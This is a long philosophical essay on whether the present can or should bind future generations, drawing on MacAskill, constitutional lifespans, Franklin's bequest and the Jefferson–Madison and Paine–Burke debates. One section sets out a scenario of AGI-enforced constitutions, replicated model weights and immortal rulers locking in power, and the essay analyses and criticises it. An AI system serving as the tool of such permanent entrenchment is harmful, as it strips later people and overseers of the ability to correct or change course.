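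Progress is also easy to exaggerate. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms by 2025 at over 70 billion. A total utilitarian might also regret smaller families. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive, if its fertility had never dropped below four children per woman. Many readers won't count that as a loss, but people in any period find it easier to talk about the moral gains their society celebrates than about losses it considers taboo.

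### Why people might not converge on the good

Carlsmith's worry would matter less if people ended up agreeing once they had enough time and information. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would both come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They mean motivated by a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A person lacks this motivation if they help the poor but would not switch to something else on learning that it was better.

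People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but they can value them for different reasons because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both fund hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape minds, the first may want undifferentiated bliss, which the second may regard as a life with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who start together and have so far gone ten metres. They are still close, but after a hundred miles even slight differences in direction would leave them far apart.

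Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups that become powerful enough to ignore their neighbours would face less of this pressure, and their values might diverge.

Better advice might not lead successors to use their freedom well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to give people far more ability to reflect, and it could clear up many disagreements that rest on mistakes about facts or logic. But people could use AI advisers the way politicians tend to use human ones, choosing those who share their outlook and asking them how to get what they already want. Many would also refuse to do what their wiser selves would advise. A person buying her partner a birthday present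 might suspect that, after ages of ethical reflection, she would give the money to strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

Wealth may help successors use their freedom a little better. As people grow richer, they gain less from spending extra money on themselves, so even those who care only weakly about others could eventually spend most of their money on them. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion a year that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as the desire to own as many galaxies as possible, or more than a rival does. Patient people who save for the distant future could come to own most of the world, but their aims could be good or bad.

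MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Suppose there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. The correct view would probably strike most people as strange, perhaps even alien. If believing it automatically motivated people, many would avoid learning it. If it didn't, they might accept it and carry on as before, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't. Now suppose instead that morality depends on what each person would value after reflection. People would have less trouble wanting what their own morality recommends, but little reason to reach the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

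The second half of the dilemma seems stronger than the first, which says that people would ignore moral truths even if they exist. That argument depends on a guess about how strange those truths are, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely if there are moral truths. Neither half matters much if the easygoing views described earlier are right, because people then wouldn't need to agree so exactly.

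### Trading across moral differences

People who disagree can still make deals. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multimillionaire who badly wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls a tiny part of the world's wealth, but most collectors would rather have his money than their coin, so he may end up with most of the coins. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, and both will think the world has improved.

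The same could happen on a vast scale. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority settle the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get a future close to the best it can imagine. Two groups can sometimes share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create people who have plenty of both.

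Trade therefore requires less of successors than convergence does. It can work even if only a minority, perhaps a very small one, comes to care about what is good, provided that minority has something to offer and can keep what it gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely route to a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target. MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments of this kind helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

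The gains from trade shrink when both sides want the same things. Suppose each group's satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources, and each has its own very particular idea of how to use a galaxy. Neither can give up a galaxy without a significant loss. Superficial similarity can reduce the gains further. Two people who think worship is the most important thing in life, but worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. In such cases a good outcome depends largely on how much the people with the right values own before trading starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, about one in a hundred of those whose satisfaction keeps growing with their resources will be altruistic.

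Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture a great many of them unless he gives her his money. If he pays, he loses money he would have used well, and if he refuses, she may torture the animals. On moral views that count bad things much more heavily than good ones, spending even a small part of the world's resources on such threats could outweigh most of what is good. Decent people are also less likely to make threats, so they may lose resources to people who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely, and they aren't sure that all sides would accept, or keep, a legal system that prevented threats.

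Trade can also fail if a few people hold all the power, because they may all lack the right views. Majority rule can block it too. If most of a town doesn't care about its salt marsh, the town may vote to build there, even though a minority would have paid twice the land's value to keep it. Some constraints on successors could help, such as rules that prevent extortion or protect minorities from needless bans.

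Someone who expects little convergence might decide to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond with an example in which almost nobody's values converge, you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future will be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be with you in charge. If you spend your life making yourself a hundred times more powerful, the future gains only about a millionth of the value it would have with you in charge. They think that if values do tend to converge, a person could plausibly do more than that by improving the odds for everyone, so people should mostly act as if convergence is possible. This argument assumes that nobody can enormously multiply their own power, so it is less reassuring about a would-be dictator who could.

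### Whether survival keeps the choice open

According to one argument, uncertainty about successors is a reason to make sure there are some. If humanity dies out, nobody can reverse the decision, but if it survives, later people can find out whether their future is good and end it if it isn't. The extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (Rozendal, 2019) quotes and disputes a 2014 version of this argument by MacAskill.

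Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, where extinction counts as 0. The expected value of survival is 70 − 30, or 40. If successors notice half of the bad futures in time to raise their value to 0, only a 15% chance of −100 remains, and the expected value rises to 70 − 15, or 55.

But what makes a future bad may also keep anyone from stopping it. If most bad futures are bad because the people in charge don't care, successors might avert only a tenth of them. The expected value is then 70 − 27, or 43, so the option adds 3 points instead of 15. Moving just 1.5 percentage points of probability from the bad future to the good one would also add 3 points, even if successors never averted anything.

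Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make this criticism of the argument even though they favour reducing extinction risk. They consider the option not to settle space. To use it well, later people would need better values than people today or a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to be willing to act on moral reasons even against strong economic incentives, and to coordinate well enough that no group settled space anyway. A little progress on each of these isn't enough, because the option is worth something only if successors make a better decision.

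Successors who met these conditions would probably have settled space fairly decently in any case. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the harm would come from futures that indifferent or malicious agents control. They expect indifferent agents to be far more common than agents with exactly opposed values, because there are vastly more ways to care about something else than to want precisely what others hate. Indifferent agents can still do enormous harm. Factory farmers, for example, want to sell meat and have no particular wish to make animals suffer.

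Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. They suppose a 50% chance that careful reflection would lead them to a view on which preventing bad things matters most, and a 50% chance of a balanced view that also values creating good things. They suppose separately that good people and indifferent people are equally likely to control the future. The value of settling space is then:

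| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Good and bad things both matter | −5 | 100 |

The option changes only one entry, from −10 to 0, because good people who found that preventing bad things matters most would stay at home. If all four cases are equally likely, the average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, but the −100 is unchanged. In a fuller model, where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option's value at 0.07.

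The essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects similar criticisms. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who objects that the argument relies on successors to avoid suffering only where they are thoughtful, modest and willing to change course. He expects most future suffering to come from accidents that become irreversible. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted there, adds that people might settle space before they have reflected together. The distances between their civilisations could then make agreement very hard, even if most of them came to regret having settled.

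A commenter on the essay doubts that reflection would help even if humans remain in control. The commenter thinks many people hold horrifying values, such as a belief in harsh retribution, and might still endorse them after careful thought. Nobody else would be reassured if paperclip maximizers paused to reflect on whether their paperclips should be green or blue.

The option could also do harm. In the example with 43 points, suppose successors avert a tenth of the bad futures but also wrongly shut down one good future in twenty. The mistake lowers the value of survival by 3.5 points to 39.5, slightly less than if nobody had the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such an option is very unlikely to have negative value, because people who held back for altruistic reasons would hardly do so in exactly the cases where settlement was good. That seems right for careful altruists, but frightened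 or dogmatic people could also decide to stop.

Option value may still matter despite the critics' arguments. Gloor grants that it raises the importance of preventing extinction quite a bit, though not overwhelmingly. Successors can also advance their predecessors' aims without sharing all of them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of people today who care about one thing and successors who care equally about three. If the successors are ten times as capable and divide their efforts evenly, they will still produce more than three times as much of the one thing as people today would. This works only if their other two aims don't conflict with it, and Yudkowsky would say that omitting an aim altogether could still ruin everything.

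Another commenter objects to the essay's title because the criticism applies to survival as a way of keeping options open, not to every attempt to give successors more choice. Making later people more caring, for example, would raise the share of bad futures they avert. If that share rose from a tenth to a half, the value of survival would return from 43 to 55.

The option's value also depends on what people are unsure about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find it most valuable to those who doubt their own moral views but expect later people to be altruistic and better informed. For example, someone who can't decide whether preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness has good reason to leave the question to such successors. But leaving it to successors does almost nothing for someone who mainly fears that they won't care about suffering at all, however long they have to think.

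## Whether the present can bind its successors at all

Someone who fears that successors won't care about suffering has a reason to bind them rather than trust them. But a constraint helps only while it lasts, and even those that governments write most carefully seldom last long.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789. They counted 792 up to 2006. States had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. Using a statistical model of survival, they estimated that more than half of all constitutions end before they are twenty years old. Another version of the paper gives a mean lifespan of 17 years. According to a summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than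 nineteen years, the age at which Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire.

If every constitution ran the same risk of ending each year, a typical life of nineteen years would imply a yearly risk of about 3.6%. About 2.6% of constitutions would then reach the age of 100, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach 200. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted, or 1.6%, have reached 100. Many of the 900 were too recent to have reached that age.

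Elkins and colleagues trace most of these endings to the head of government. A president who wants more power than the constitution allows first decides whether to overstep its limits. If she does, she can make the constitution fit her behaviour, by amending it or getting a court to reinterpret it, or she can suspend or replace it. A war may tempt her to overstep, while the prospect of punishment discourages her. If the constitution is easy to amend, she has less reason to suspend or replace it. Their results fit this account. Crises endanger constitutions, while a legitimate adoption process and a flexible amendment procedure protect them, and such features can add decades to a constitution's life.

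Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, and Ginsburg and Melton think the best thing about it is how easy it is to change. Flexible constitutions tend to last longer, though this may partly be because politicians who already respect the rules can safely make them easy to amend. Even so, founders who want their constitution to last and bind their successors face a problem. They should let later people amend it, but those people can then remove whatever the founders most wanted to keep. In the town behind the sea wall, the law on the wall's height might survive for centuries because the council can change "four metres" to "five".

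But a constitution's contents can outlive it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and the constitution before it, and 0.98 between an amended constitution and its earlier version (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Some of the resemblance between old and new constitutions probably comes from features that nearly all constitutions share. Still, founders can sometimes bind people who reject them. The dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution, which remained in force, with significant amendments, after the country returned to democracy.

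### Benjamin Franklin's two hundred years

Franklin tried to reach much further ahead, with far less power than a government has. In June 1789, ten months before he died, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city was to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there and had two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. After a hundred years, he expected each fund to hold £131,000. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which it would have £4,061,000 to share with its state. His arithmetic was sound, since money at 5% grows about 131-fold in a century.

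The table compares his forecast for each city with what happened. It converts pounds at $4.44, the rate at which Boston received its money, and does not adjust for inflation.

| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $582,000 | about $391,000 | about $100,000 |
| After 200 years | $18 million | $4.65 million | $2.26 million |

The first Boston figure follows from a payment that the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts recorded in *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), and the second comes from the same court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). For Philadelphia, the first balance comes from Schwartz's *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* (2009) and the second from the newspaper columnist Clark DeLeon (1993). The final balances add up to about $6.9 million, though the historian Bruce Yenawine's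 *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995) puts the total at $6.5 million. Either total is less than a fifth of the $36 million that Franklin predicted. Slightly slower growth than he expected caused much of the shortfall. Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in its first century instead of 5%, which left it a third below the forecast.

The loans failed sooner than the savings did. Boston lent out nearly all the money at first, but less than 6% was on loan to tradesmen by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866, and the last such loan dates from about 1886. According to the court's 1960 judgment, the causes were the difficulty of finding guarantors, changes in the economy and the decline of apprenticeship, to which Franklin had tied the loans. Boston's managers put most of the money into an insurance company instead. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the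 last fifty years, and ended with half as much as Boston. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* reports that the problems in both cities included defaults, incomplete records and graft.

Even deciding who should manage the money became a problem. Franklin had named Boston's selectmen, the town's governing board, together with the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. When Boston became a city in 1822, aldermen replaced the selectmen and took over their role in the fund. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had no authority over the fund, which they had helped run for eighty years.

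Franklin had much more success with the dates he set than with his loans. His heirs sued for the money in 1890 and lost. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give the money to a technical school that the first century's payout had helped to build. A court refused to allow this because it thought Franklin had meant to make large gifts to future generations as well as loans. The trust ran until June 1991. Courts could enforce the dates by comparing what people did with what Franklin had written, but they could not supply the willing managers, borrowers and guarantors that his loans continually needed.

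Franklin also set fewer conditions the further ahead he looked. He let the cities choose their own public works after a century and attached no purpose to the final payment, "not presuming to carry my views farther". Philadelphia's mayor suggested spending the city's share on a party starring Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin, but a judge directed most of it towards helping high-school graduates enter trades, crafts and applied sciences, which is close to what Benjamin Franklin had originally wanted.

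### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The record suggests that present decisions can affect people two centuries away but are unlikely to control anything for a million years. Some writers think this could change within decades. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines their central concept, lock-in, most carefully. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

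Under this definition, lock-in can happen even while things keep changing. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times over the following centuries, but people could still rule out many long-run outcomes that had been likely before. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the same test to values. They say global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before, and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it.

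In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape. Some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time and simply never will. Defining it as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. And nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before something counts as lock-in. He therefore prefers to talk about *persistent path-dependence*, which has three conditions:

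- The effect could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
- It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, even if that life is very long.
- It changes how good people should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

An effect can meet two of these conditions and fail the other. Calculus may matter for as long as anyone does mathematics, but someone else would have discovered it anyway. The effects of Franklin's loans depended on his choices, but they probably won't last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. A man who misses a train may change who is born for the rest of time, but nobody can say whether that makes the future better or worse.

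People who expect most effects to wash out often treat extinction as the exception, but MacAskill thinks it is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the region has only a one in four chance of staying empty. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems. Anyone who thinks it is worth more than that must believe that human civilisation would be better than its replacements. MacAskill argues that someone who believes this can't easily insist that nobody can judge which of two human futures would be better.

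### Why the past may stop being a guide

People have always died, and they have never been able to choose their heirs' values precisely or build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes after death. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove all of these limits and many of the surprises that have upset earlier rulers' plans. He compares history to a ball on a roulette wheel, which eventually comes to rest.

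His most detailed example involves artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write the constitution, in as much detail as it likes.
2. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
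3. Give the AGI the means to do so. It might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police machine could have a design that makes it obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and watch for anyone building machines with other loyalties.
4. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
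5. Reload the original whenever necessary to check that later systems still have the same goals, since they may change as they learn.

These steps would deal with much of what has ended earlier constitutions. In Elkins and colleagues' account, a president can discard a constitution if nobody stops her, but here the army and police would refuse to help. The constitution would also be harder to reinterpret. MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

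This does not require a single power to dominate the world. One country could bind itself in the same way, and the result would last if it could keep its share of global power. Two countries could also bind each other by treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police machines would enforce it. Some of these treaties might benefit both countries by avoiding the losses of war.

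Very long lives could have a similar effect, because a ruler who never dies never has a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing is a less extreme case that would still let the people who hold power at the crucial moment keep it.

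Rulers who did die might still design their successors. MacAskill expects most new minds to be artificial, with preferences that their makers choose, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then make sure that every citizen approved of him, and would need no secret police. Moral views could also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works this way, loving parents could end it by giving their children exactly their own moral views.

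People might also change themselves. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and a party loyalist could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Even moderate people might face pressure to make themselves unable to hold views their neighbours find repugnant. Such changes would matter most if the people who made them stayed in power for a very long time.

MacAskill's other mechanisms make disruption less likely. If power became concentrated in one government, no rival could force it to change. A world dictator might still decide to step down or rethink his values, so the outcome wouldn't be settled at once. But MacAskill thinks people who win such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Society could also become more stable once people had invented nearly everything worth inventing, because new inventions would no longer upset the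 existing order.

Even without a world ruler, power could stay in the same hands if territory became far easier to defend than to conquer. Castles once gave defenders such an advantage, until attackers found ways to overcome it. If star systems are permanently easy to defend, their first owners could keep them for ever, so the rule for handing them out would be extremely important. First come, first served would favour whoever is strongest at the time, while an auction would favour whoever is richest. MacAskill thinks star systems could be claimed surprisingly soon after AI starts to drive very fast growth. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

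### Lock-in escape velocity

None of this technology has to be ready when the binding begins. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find a way to stay for another 20 years, and during those 20 they find a way to stay for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The doubling matters a great deal. If each term of office is 10 years and the leaders have a 90% chance of securing the next one, their chance of lasting a hundred terms, or a thousand years, is about 1 in 38,000. If each term is instead twice as long as the last, ten terms cover more than 10,000 years, and the leaders have a 35% chance of lasting that long. If the risk of failure also halves each time, the chance that they never lose power is about 81%, the same as humanity's chance of survival when successors halve the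 risk of extinction each century. But nothing guarantees the doubling, and many governments have secured ten years in power and then failed to secure the next twenty.

The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build an institution that lasts for ever. MacAskill thinks it may already have passed. The American founders wrote liberal values into the United States Constitution, and these have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States is first to build superintelligence, and AGI-enforced institutions based on those values follow, the founders will have shaped the very distant future roughly as they would have wished.

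MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and the two are equally likely today. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer could put the odds at about 79 to 21 in either direction. Even if MacAskill is right, much would remain undecided. His figure is a judgement, not a result derived from data or a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

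### Reasons for doubt

Nearly all the mechanisms depend on AGI and on the rapid technological progress that might follow. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" begins within ten years at more than one in three. Because the six mechanisms share these assumptions, they aren't six independent chances of lock-in. If AGI comes late, most of the mechanisms will too. The five steps also fail unless someone knows how to give AGI a precise goal that lasts for ever, and the forecasts don't cover when anyone will know this.

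A reader of that summary asks what happens if there are several immortal rulers or AGI-enforced institutions with conflicting values. They might fight until one wiped out the others. Natural selection would then continue, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. MacAskill would presumably reply that one power may dominate, or that defence may become so easy that nobody bothers to attack. But every earlier period when defenders had the advantage has ended. An institution that can't revise its goals may also be at a disadvantage against rivals that can. For example, a country whose constitution forbids some new weapon would depend on its neighbours to forbid it too.

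The constitution may also contain mistakes. If ten stored copies of an AGI each run an independent 10% risk of destruction over a century, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But every copy contains the same mistakes, and any later system that preserves them will pass a check against the original. If an AGI had enforced Franklin's will, hardly anyone would have met his conditions for a loan by 1890. If the AGI had followed his exact words, the money would have sat idle, which he had hoped to avoid. If it had followed his purpose, it would have had to decide what he wanted most, as the Massachusetts court did in 1960, and the result would have depended on its judgement. A procedure for revision could allow for mistakes, but anyone who used it would then have some power to undo the rest of the constitution.

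A serious error doesn't make the binding any weaker. It just binds successors to an outcome that nobody wanted.

It's also unclear whether self-modification would make values more stable. Someone who can make himself certain of his religion can just as easily replace it with another, and if values were that easy to change, they might follow fashion. Early changes could lead people to very different values, as each new preference influenced what they chose next. But changes that prevent further change would tend to accumulate, since people can drift into them and not out again. If 1% of the people who haven't yet fixed their values do so each year, 63% will have fixed them after one century and more than 99% after five. Values would then be stable, but if people had fixed them in thousands of different ways, nobody could have predicted whether the result would be good. Even fixed values might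 not be permanent, because someone else with the same technology might be able to change them by force.

### Binding that nobody intends, or that someone else does

These doubts apply more to the claim that anyone could bind successors to a chosen outcome than to the claim that successors will be bound. Parents who design their children, believers who strengthen their own faith and companies that claim the nearest stars might together close off most of the future through their separate choices, without any of them meaning to. MacAskill also expects governments to have strong reasons to protect themselves during a period of rapid change. For example, they might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons and later find that it keeps them in power.

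Others may bind the future on purpose. Leaders have often tried to entrench their power or beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, the Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 people in an attempt to eradicate Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 no trace of the sect remained in Europe. Decent people can feel the same temptation. MacAskill points out that someone who fears a fascist takeover can find it reckless to leave the future open, and a fascist could say the same about liberal democrats.

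Suppose ten powers each have an independent 10% chance of locking in their own values. The chance that none of them does is 35%. If one power gives up the attempt and the other nine continue, the chance rises only to 39%. In practice it would probably rise by less, because one of the nine might take the opportunity the tenth gave up. To keep the future open, the tenth power would also have to restrain the others, perhaps through temporary agreements, and any agreement strong enough to do that would itself be a constraint.

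## Whether the present has a right to bind its successors

If the founders' law on the height of the sea wall turns out exactly right and the town stays dry for two hundred years, a resident might still object that the founders had no right to decide the height of her wall. Better forecasting wouldn't resolve her objection, because she isn't claiming they made a mistake.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

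In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson denies that one generation has any right to bind another. He starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take what it yields but do not own it outright.

Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society. His children or creditors may receive it, but only because society's laws give it to them. He therefore has no natural right to burden the land with debts that outlive him. Otherwise, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would belong to the dead. A whole generation has only the combined rights of its members, so it can't leave such debts to its successors either. And while a law can make an heir pay a dead man's debts, no such law applies between successive generations, which Jefferson compares to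 independent nations.

If everyone in a generation turned 21 on the same day and died on the same day 34 years later, they could borrow for 34 years at first, for 33 a year later, and so on. Real generations overlap, so Jefferson asks how long it takes for most of the adults who made a contract to die. He takes the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at 23,994 deaths and imagines a society in which that many people are born each year and die at those ages. This society always contains 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 are over 21. By his count, 10,675 people turn 21 each year. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years.

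A rough check supports him. The number of adults stays constant, so about 10,675 of them must die each year. If all the dead came from the original group, half of it would be gone in 16.3 years. Some of the dead came of age later, so the original group takes a little longer to halve.

Jefferson concludes that debts, laws and constitutions all lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing them longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He imagines Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa for a feast, paying nothing for 19 years, and promising that its successors will then pay 12⅝% a year for ever. At 5% interest, an unpaid debt of 100 grows to about 253 in 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12⅝. Jefferson thinks the successors owe nothing. He also hopes that a limit on borrowing would discourage wars.

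Jefferson argues that the power to repeal laws they dislike is not enough to make successors free, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. A law with what is now called a sunset clause lapses by itself, so no one has to overcome these obstacles to end it.

The nineteen-year term fits Jefferson's principle only loosely. If 60% of adults vote for a law and its supporters die at the same rate as everyone else, they stop being a majority of all adults after about five and a half years. Someone who turns 21 the day after the vote still has to wait nineteen years for the law to lapse. The principle was not new. *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan, 1993) describes much of the letter as commonplace at the time.

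### Madison's reply

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that he admired the idea but doubted it would work. He took debts, constitutions and ordinary laws separately. His answer about debts is the most damaging to Jefferson's principle. He argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives it only in its natural state. The dead added improvements, and people who enjoy them may have to carry out the wishes that came with them. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as a debt incurred to repel a conquest, and Madison thought the United States' debt might be of this kind. He proposed that the living should not owe more than the dead gave them.

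Suppose the founders could borrow £20 million to build a wall that would save the town £1 million a year for a century. Ignoring interest, repaying the loan over 40 years would cost £500,000 a year. Under Jefferson's limit they would have to repay it within 19 years, at about £1.05 million a year, which is more than the wall would save. They might then decide not to build it, and their successors would inherit neither the debt nor the wall.

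Madison's test needs care, because a benefit doesn't always create a debt. If a stranger paints your house while you are away, you don't owe him the price of the paint. Successors likewise can't refuse a wall that already exists, and they may value it less than the founders did. The test also works better for debts than for commands. A wall might justify asking successors to pay for it, but it hardly justifies forbidding them to build a different one.

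Madison worries that revising a constitution so often would make government unstable. The government would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision would create new factions. If the old constitution lapsed before people agreed on another, they might have no government at all. He also worries that letting ordinary laws expire would endanger property. Most property rights depend on law, so they would vanish every 19 years unless somebody renewed them in time. Land would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to improve it.

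Madison also argues that the obstacles Jefferson sees to repealing a law make it just as hard to renew one. If a law expires while the town council is deadlocked, nobody is in charge, whereas a permanent law would have left the founders in charge. A faction that profits from disorder would then only have to block the renewal.

Madison's solution is tacit consent, which we may infer when people live under a law and don't object. He argues that Jefferson needs this idea too, because Jefferson assumes that a majority may bind everyone else. In Madison's view, majorities have no natural right to do this. People must first agree to majority rule, and strictly speaking the agreement must be unanimous. Anyone who comes of age later has accepted that rule only silently, if at all. So if silence can't count as consent, a majority vote can't bind a new adult even on the day it is taken.

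Madison had little hope that the United States would adopt Jefferson's principle, but he would have liked to see it serve as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens". Used this way, the principle gives a reason to look closely at how a law will burden later people, instead of setting a date on which every law lapses.

### Paine, Burke and the authority of the dead

Silence is evidence of consent only if objecting could change something. Paine makes this distinction in *The Rights of Man*, his 1791 attack on Edmund Burke. He thinks an old law keeps its force because the living could repeal it and don't, so he accepts the ordinary power of repeal that Jefferson found inadequate. But if a law's makers declare it unrepealable, the living have no way to refuse it and so can't consent to it either.

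Burke cited a declaration in which Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, submitted the English people and their posterity to William and Mary "for ever". Paine replies that Parliament might as well have voted itself immortal. No parent can control a child past the age of 21, so he asks how a parliament could control everyone for all time. He compares the claim to slavery, arguing that one generation can no more own the next than one man can own another.

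Paine also argues, less convincingly, that the dead and the unborn can have no obligations to each other because they are two "nonentities" that can never meet. If so, the Parliament of 1688 owed later people nothing, and it is hard to see how it could have wronged them, yet he accuses it of tyranny over them. He could instead say that the living people who enforce the old law commit the wrong, which seems a better argument.

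In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. His reason is that science, art and virtue take many generations to achieve their aims. A generation that discards everything it inherited breaks off work that earlier generations began and later ones would have continued. Burke also defends prescription, the rule that long possession gives a title to property, and is appalled that France's National Assembly ignored it when it confiscated the church's lands.

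Much of this concerns living people. If a family has farmed a field for a century and planned their lives around it, taking it away harms them, whatever their great-grandparents wanted. Where Burke does rely on the dead, the idea of partnership supports him less than he thinks. Today's residents were the unborn partners when the founders were alive, and the founders were hardly treating them as partners if they settled every future question before those residents arrived.

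Paine also faces the objection that natural rights make every government illegitimate. Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to the government they were born under, whether its founders are alive or dead. *Thomas Paine versus Edmund Burke, Part 4*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, finds no direct answer to this objection in Paine.

### Shaping what successors want

The writer C. S. Lewis feared that one generation could bind its successors in a way they would never want to escape. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Aeroplanes can carry passengers or drop bombs, and their owners decide who may fly. Over time, this becomes the power of earlier generations over later ones. Earlier generations can use contraception to determine whether later people exist, and selective breeding to determine what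 they are like.

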